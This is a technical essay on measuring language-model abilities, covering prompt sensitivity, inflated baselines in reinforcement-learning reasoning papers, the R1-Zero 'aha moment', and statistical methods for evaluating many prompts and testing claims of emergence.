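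These results support the criticism of earlier papers better than they support the title. Depending on the wording of the review prompt, one round of self-correction lowered Llama 2's score on GSM8K from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%. With only 200 questions, the smaller drops could be due to chance. None of the three wordings helped, but a few failed prompts are weak evidence that no prompt would work. Researchers continued to disagree. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in self-correction and tries to address it.

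### Training gains and the starting score

By 2025, researchers were focusing less on asking models to check their work and more on training them to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. The claimed gain is the score after training minus the score before, so it depends on the prompt used for the "before" score.

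In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much by testing two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math series, which many researchers had used for such experiments. A template is the fixed text around each question. The first two columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model | 7B model, MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
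| DeepSeek's R1 template, which describes a dialogue with an assistant | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

It is odd for a base model to do best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined directly to their answers in the original training text, so a bare question would resemble that text more closely than a templated one.

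They then trained the smaller model with three of these formats. Given suitable practice problems, it reached about 40% with each. The gain from training was therefore about 32 points with DeepSeek's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with the bare question. Much of the training with DeepSeek's template went into restoring abilities the model already had but the template had suppressed.

### Can random rewards teach a model to reason?

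Low starting scores became a public issue after several popular papers reported that reinforcement learning worked with almost no information. The most surprising, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised the model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.6 points, and rewarding right answers raised it by 28.8.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers reporting gains from training in 2025 and found that most gave starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than others had measured for the original model. They argue that better prompts, recommended temperatures and better ways of extracting answers from the output could have produced much of the improvement without training.

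*Spurious Rewards* used a starting score of about 49%, while a standardised test of the same model gave 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated with the standardised starting score and the same final scores.

| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.8 points | About 14 points |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 points | About 9 points |
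| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 points | About 6 points |
| The right format | 16.4 points | About 1 point |

This calculation is also flawed, because the two scores now come from different set-ups. A better set-up might have raised the final scores too, in which case the original gains could be about right. Checking this would require testing the trained models in the better set-up, but Chandak and colleagues could not find released weights for these papers. So the criticism shows that the evidence for the gains was poor, but the gains may still be real. Liu and colleagues' results make the criticism more plausible. In their tests, the same model scored 50.6% on MATH500 with Qwen's template and 69.0% with the question alone, a wider gap than the one between the two disputed starting scores.

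*Spurious Rewards* reports that the rewards that worked for Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which suggests that training was bringing out habits Qwen already had. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a possible mechanism when they gave several training algorithms a choice between two equally good actions. A standard algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO, the one DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, drifted towards whichever action the model had preferred at the start. If a model's usual approach is also its best, reinforcing it could raise the score even when the rewards are random.

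In the conference paper *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this and similar claims, such as that a single training example can work as well as a full dataset. They trace the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task.

### Re-measuring the published gains

The standardised score of 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested published reasoning models with the same software and hardware, suitable templates, and settings tuned for each model.

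Much of the earlier evidence came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 questions a year, so one extra right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated each test with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the small tests. Moving one model between computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The team therefore averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH500.

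| Starting model | Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Before further training | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| | Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| | FastCuRL (reinforcement learning) | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base model | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
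| | Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo (reinforcement learning) | 14.0% | 4.3% | 77.9% |
| | Open Reasoner Zero (reinforcement learning) | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| | OpenThinker (trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1) | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

The Open-RS models' developers reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests, but those gains almost disappear when the models are re-tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR is the only model in its group with robust gains. That seems a little harsh on FastCuRL, which matches or beats DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks they used. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run, so FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is unlikely to come from the choice of seeds.

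In the lower half of the table, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. SimpleRL-Zoo gains 13 points on MATH500 over the base model but less than 1 over Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which anyone could already download. Open Reasoner Zero scores higher than that version on five of the six benchmarks, and OpenThinker, which was trained to imitate worked solutions, scores higher still, so some gains remain against a fair baseline.

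Some gains also failed to carry over to new questions. LIMR, another model trained by reinforcement learning, beat its base model by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored 1 point below it on AIME 2025. Even careful critics such as Liu and colleagues had trouble with so small a test. They reported 43.3% on AIME 2024 for their own model, Oat-Zero-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0%. That was still above the base model's 20.7%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no real gain on AIME 2025.

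### The "aha moment"

The most famous claim about this kind of training concerns R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the company reported longer and better answers as training went on, and an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written. Many readers took this as a new ability produced by training alone.

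Others had already noticed such second thoughts in the base models used to imitate R1-Zero, but had not checked DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek started from. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 mathematics problems with DeepSeek's own template. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with second thoughts weren't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) concludes that reflection alone can't define an aha moment, since it can be present before reinforcement learning starts.

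The answers also grow longer partly because GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token in a 100-token answer receives 0.01 of it, and each token in a 1,000-token answer only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and another adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy didn't fall.

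None of this explains R1-Zero's higher scores. The problem that templates caused for Qwen doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which answered more questions with DeepSeek's template than without one. However, the base model's responses already contained reflection, so reinforcement learning made it more frequent rather than introducing it.

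## How many prompts are enough, and how should their results be combined?

Ten varied prompts are often enough to estimate a model's average score, but failure on all ten is weak evidence that the model can't do a task. A test of emergence also needs the same prompts at every model size, because the claim is about the shape of the curve of score against size, and a prompt that suits one size may not suit another. Newer methods reduce the computation needed to evaluate many prompts, but someone still has to decide which prompts to include.

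### Testing one claim, step by step

Suppose a paper reports that models can add three-digit numbers from 13 billion parameters up, but not below. A full test takes six steps.

1. Write the claim out in full: the models, items, prompt, scoring method and metric, and the score that counts as being able to add.
2. Repeat the test with the original prompt on every model size that is still available.
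3. Check that the new scores agree with the published ones within error. With 1,000 fresh items and accuracy near 60%, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 2.2. A gap of more than 4 or 5 points therefore needs an explanation before the test goes any further.
4. Write down a rule for choosing prompts before seeing any results, and draw the set from it. The rule might combine four phrasings, including a bare sum and a story about apples, with five layouts.
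5. Run every prompt on every model size, with the same items and scoring.
6. Draw one curve per prompt, and check whether the rise appears at the same size in each.

The rule for choosing prompts must specify which differences between prompts to average over. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest checking whether the published result specifies the feature that differs. "Two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples, so a tester should report results with no examples and with two examples separately. Papers rarely specify the wording of the instructions or the order of the options, so a tester can vary these and average the results. In doubtful cases, Li and Ni recommend reporting results separately, because separating settings that turn out to agree only reduces statistical power somewhat.

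### More questions can't remove prompt error

A score based on $N$ items and $V$ prompts has two main sources of error. If accuracy is $a$ and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{V}}$$

At 60% accuracy with $\sigma$ = 5 points, this gives:

| | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 30 prompts |
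|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 5.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 items | 5.0 points | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |

Testing ten times as many items with one prompt barely reduces the error, while using ten prompts cuts it by more than half. A prompt that raises or lowers scores does so across the whole test, so adding items only makes the score for that one prompt more precise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller formula that also covers judges and temperature. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a slightly wrong score.

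How much the items contribute to the error depends on what the score is meant to describe. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, the first term under the root disappears, and the error with ten prompts is 1.6 points.

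A standard deviation of 5 points is high but plausible. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks with many versions of the prompts. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the standard deviation across versions was about 3 points or less. In the other three, it was between 5.6 and 7.1.

Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on results. When Messing tested recent models on MMLU, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the error variance. On a safety benchmark where other models graded the answers, wording accounted for less than 0.5%, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that varies everything a little, then using the main test's budget where the pilot found the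 most variation. On MMLU, this meant using every available question before adding prompts. At large budgets, this approach roughly halved the error compared with using one prompt throughout.

Some designs use less compute than running every prompt on every question. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends cutting the number of questions before using fewer than three wordings of each. Faghih and colleagues found that, on five of their six benchmarks, running two wordings of half the questions estimated average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy. Both take the same amount of compute.

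Neither design repeats identical prompts, which makes sense for questions with definite answers but not for open-ended writing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation between runs of the same prompt made up 11–34% of the total variance, so a difference between two prompts run once each could easily be noise.

### The gap between model sizes

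Errors in each model's score matter less for a claim of emergence than errors in the *gap* between sizes. For a prompt $p$, the gap is

$$D_p = S(\text{large}, p) - S(\text{small}, p)$$

A prompt that helps both models equally leaves the gap unchanged. When both models' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between prompts and a correlation of $\rho$, the gap has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

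| Correlation between the models, $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the gap ($\sigma$ = 5) | Error of the average gap, 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the same prompts suit both) | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 0 (no relation) | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| −0.5 (prompts that suit one tend to hurt the other) | 8.7 points | 2.7 points |

How well a prompt works on one model is often only weakly correlated with how well it works on another, at least between different model families. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models and found a weak correlation for most pairs of models. Models of different sizes within one family may be more alike, but this isn't guaranteed. On HellaSwag, the gap between the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models was 0, 15 or 10 points, depending on which of three prompts they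 received.

The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate $D_p$ for each prompt and see how much it varies. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does this with a t-test in which each prompt counts as one observation:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{V}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average gap and $s_D$ is its standard deviation over the $V$ prompts. Answers to the same prompt share its advantage or handicap, so they aren't independent, and counting each one as an observation would wrongly give a much larger $t$.

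Averaging results across prompts can hide a change in which model scores higher. Li and Ni tested 15 open models on ARC-Easy, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks. Every model answered every question in 16 versions (four wordings of the instructions, each with four orders of the options), once without solved examples and once with two. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, even though it scored lower without examples.

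There were 16 such reversals among 270 pairs, but 15 involved Llama-3.2-3B, so they mostly reflect one model's difficulty with one format. Its average accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the two examples were in the same message as the question. The drop disappeared when the examples came as earlier turns of a conversation.

The wording of the instructions made much less difference. Li and Ni picked winners using two of the four wordings and checked them on the other two, which reversed the result in only 34 of 1,324 checks. Four new wordings, written after the results were in, reversed 1 of 93 results on ARC-Easy. A handful of wordings therefore seems enough to show which of two models is better when the gap is clear, at least on multiple-choice tests answered by letter. Locating a jump takes more varied prompts, because these all ask for a letter.

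A claim of emergence also says that the rise is sudden. With three neighbouring sizes, a simple measure of suddenness is the difference between two steps:

$$J_p = \big[S(3,p) - S(2,p)\big] - \big[S(2,p) - S(1,p)\big]$$

In the earlier worked example with three answer formats, $J_p$ is about 25 points for the format that only large models can handle and zero for the other two. If $J_p$ is large for every prompt in a varied set, the jump doesn't depend on the prompt. If it's large for only a few, the jump in the original paper is probably a property of those prompts.

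### How many failures show that a model can't do a task?

Suppose that a share $q$ of all reasonable prompts brings out an ability. If a tester draws $k$ prompts independently, the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-q)^k$$

| Share of prompts that work, $q$ | Chance that 10 prompts all fail | Prompts needed to cut this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
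| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten failures in a row are good evidence that most prompts don't work, but up to about a quarter of prompts could still work. Knowing that most prompts fail may be enough for an ordinary user, but it isn't enough for a safety test, since someone who wants the ability can keep trying prompts.

The calculation assumes independent prompts, and paraphrases of one format are far from independent. Suppose that 30 prompts use only three formats, and that each format works either in every wording or in none. If 10% of formats work, the chance of missing the ability is $0.9^3$, or 73%, compared with 4% for 30 independent prompts. Varying the format, the solved examples and the room for reasoning is therefore more useful than writing many paraphrases.

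Trying more prompts also makes false successes more likely. If a model without the ability has a 2% chance of passing with any one prompt, it has a 44% chance of passing with at least one of 29 prompts. A tester who finds a prompt that works should run it again on new items before saying the model has the ability.

### Estimating many prompts from a few answers

Running 100 prompts in full costs 100 times as much as running one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method called PromptEval, which borrows a model from educational testing. Each prompt $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference:

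$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The tester runs a random sample of prompt–question pairs, balanced so that every prompt and every question is used about equally often. A program then estimates the quality of each prompt and the difficulty of each question, and uses these estimates to predict the results for the pairs that weren't run. Averaging the real and predicted results for each prompt gives its estimated score, and these scores form a distribution. The estimates improve if the program also uses features of the prompts, such as their line breaks or a numerical summary of their text.

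Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete results for three benchmarks, including 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompts. It usually estimated the median prompt's score well from 200 answers, which is about 1% of the full set on MMLU, but it needed more data to estimate the scores of the best and worst few prompts. They estimated that measuring the whole distribution well takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary runs. The method's advantage over simple averaging shrank when they repeated the experiment with a fifth of the prompts.

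The formula implies that a better prompt improves the model's chances on every question, but in the GPT-4o results, the same change of wording helped on some questions and hurt on others. PromptEval is therefore better for estimating a benchmark's average score than for finding the questions that depend on wording.

The complete MMLU results also show how easily noise can be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt. Scores averaged over subjects changed little between prompts, but within a single subject, the best and worst prompts typically differed by around 10 points. With 100 prompts and an average of about 250 questions per subject, chance alone could produce a gap that large.

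ReliableEval, the method that Lior and colleagues propose, estimates how many prompts a test needs. It has four steps:

1. Choose an error margin and how often the result may miss it. They suggest 1 percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the permitted changes, such as different instructions, option orders, labels and separators.
3. Run one reference model many times (100 in their experiments) with a new random choice of these features each time. Then find the smallest number of runs whose average nearly always falls within the margin of the average of all 100.
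4. Run every model that many times, and report the whole spread of scores.

A rough formula shows what to expect. If each run is an independent draw, the number needed for a margin of $\epsilon$ is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

A margin of 1 point requires 11 runs if the standard deviation is 2 points and 68 if it is 5. With a margin of 2 points, the 68 drops to 17. ReliableEval may recommend too few runs when scores vary a lot, because it appears to draw its smaller samples from the same 100 runs it treats as the ground truth. If so, it would recommend about 41 runs instead of 68 for a standard deviation of 5 points.

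Lior and colleagues found that the number of prompts needed differs between benchmarks and models. To save money, they suggest setting it with a small model, since Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B. In a test of emergence, this could lead to too few prompts. A small model's scores may vary very little if it performs at chance on every prompt, while the scores of a model near the threshold vary a lot. It is safer to set the number with the model closest to the claimed jump.

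### Why the best prompt keeps changing

Testers often try several prompts and keep only the one with the highest score. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether this consistently picks the same prompt. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and ranked them on five different random subsets of questions. The table gives their results for subsets of 200 questions.

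| Model | Benchmark | Average rank correlation between two subsets | Pairs of subsets with the same best prompt | Different winners in five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 2 of 10 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 2 of 10 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 1 of 10 | 4 |

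The correlations are high because the rankings mostly place the same prompts at the bottom. The good prompts score so close together that a different set of questions can change which one ranks first. If a paper reports that one prompt was the best of 20 after 200 questions, that result is probably due to luck as much as to the prompt.

Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary. If a prompt has an average score of $\bar{s}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over $K$ subsets, the tester picks the one with the highest value of

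$$\bar{s} - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

with $z$ = 1 in their tests. They chose prompts on four subsets and measured accuracy on the fifth. Over 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, this rule beat the plain average six times, lost four times and tied eight times. The largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, but scores in that condition had a standard deviation of about 13 points. This is weak evidence for the rule, though their finding about unstable winners doesn't depend on it.

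### Average, best or worst prompt?

Once a tester has scores from many prompts, there are several ways to summarise them, each suited to a different question.

| Summary | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average or median | How well does the model do with a typical prompt? | Depends on which prompts are in the set |
| Best prompt | Can the model do the task at all? | Rises with the number of prompts tried |
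| Worst prompt | Can users rely on the model however they ask? | One faulty prompt can ruin it |

Access@$k$ and Reliable@$k$ answer similar questions about individual items.

The best score rises as the tester tries more prompts, even if the model doesn't change. If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 is about 8 points above the average and the best of 100 is about 13 points above it. Two models' best scores are comparable only if the tester tried the same number of prompts on both. Quantiles avoid most of this problem. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95% quantile to estimate what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile to estimate what an unskilled user might get.

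The choice of summary can decide whether a jump appears. These are the scores from the worked example with three answer formats:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best format for each size | 46% | 54% | 61% | 69% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 41% | 53% | 61% |
| Worst format for each size | 26% | 28% | 44% | 48% |

The best scores rise steadily, the worst scores jump at the third model size, and the average has a mild bend that none of the three formats produces. The best scores are the most useful for finding when the underlying knowledge appears, while the worst are more useful for deciding which size is safe to build on. A paper that reports the average should at least show the separate curves too.

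Real data can show similar differences. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models protect personal information that involves several people. Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 7.7 points on average, 5.7 in the worst case and 1.2 in the best. But each case is one question in one phrasing, so the best and worst cases partly reflect how hard the questions are, and both models' best scores were close to 100%.

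### How a set of prompts can mislead

A tester who chooses prompts after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who examined studies that use language models to label text. Baumann and colleagues could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant results by choosing the model and prompt. Writing down the rule for choosing prompts before seeing any results, and publishing it with the results for every prompt, makes this much harder.

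Tuning prompts on the test items is a milder version of the same problem. Researchers can avoid this by choosing prompts on practice items and reporting the score on separate items.

Paraphrases can also change the question. Faghih and colleagues checked theirs for this and discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, since near-copies add little. If 2% of paraphrases changed the question, a model's average score would fall by at most 2 points. But about 15% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty version, and a worst-case score could mark the model as failing all of those questions even if it answered every valid version correctly. Anyone reporting worst-case scores should therefore check whether the failed prompts changed the question.

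Giving every model the same prompt isn't always fair. In a test of emergence, small models are usually the ones that a bad prompt could put at a disadvantage. Choosing a separate prompt for each model size avoids this, provided that every size gets the same candidate prompts and the same number of practice items, and is then scored on new items. The shared-prompt curves are still worth reporting, because comparing the two sets of curves shows how much of the gap between sizes closes when each model gets a prompt that suits it.
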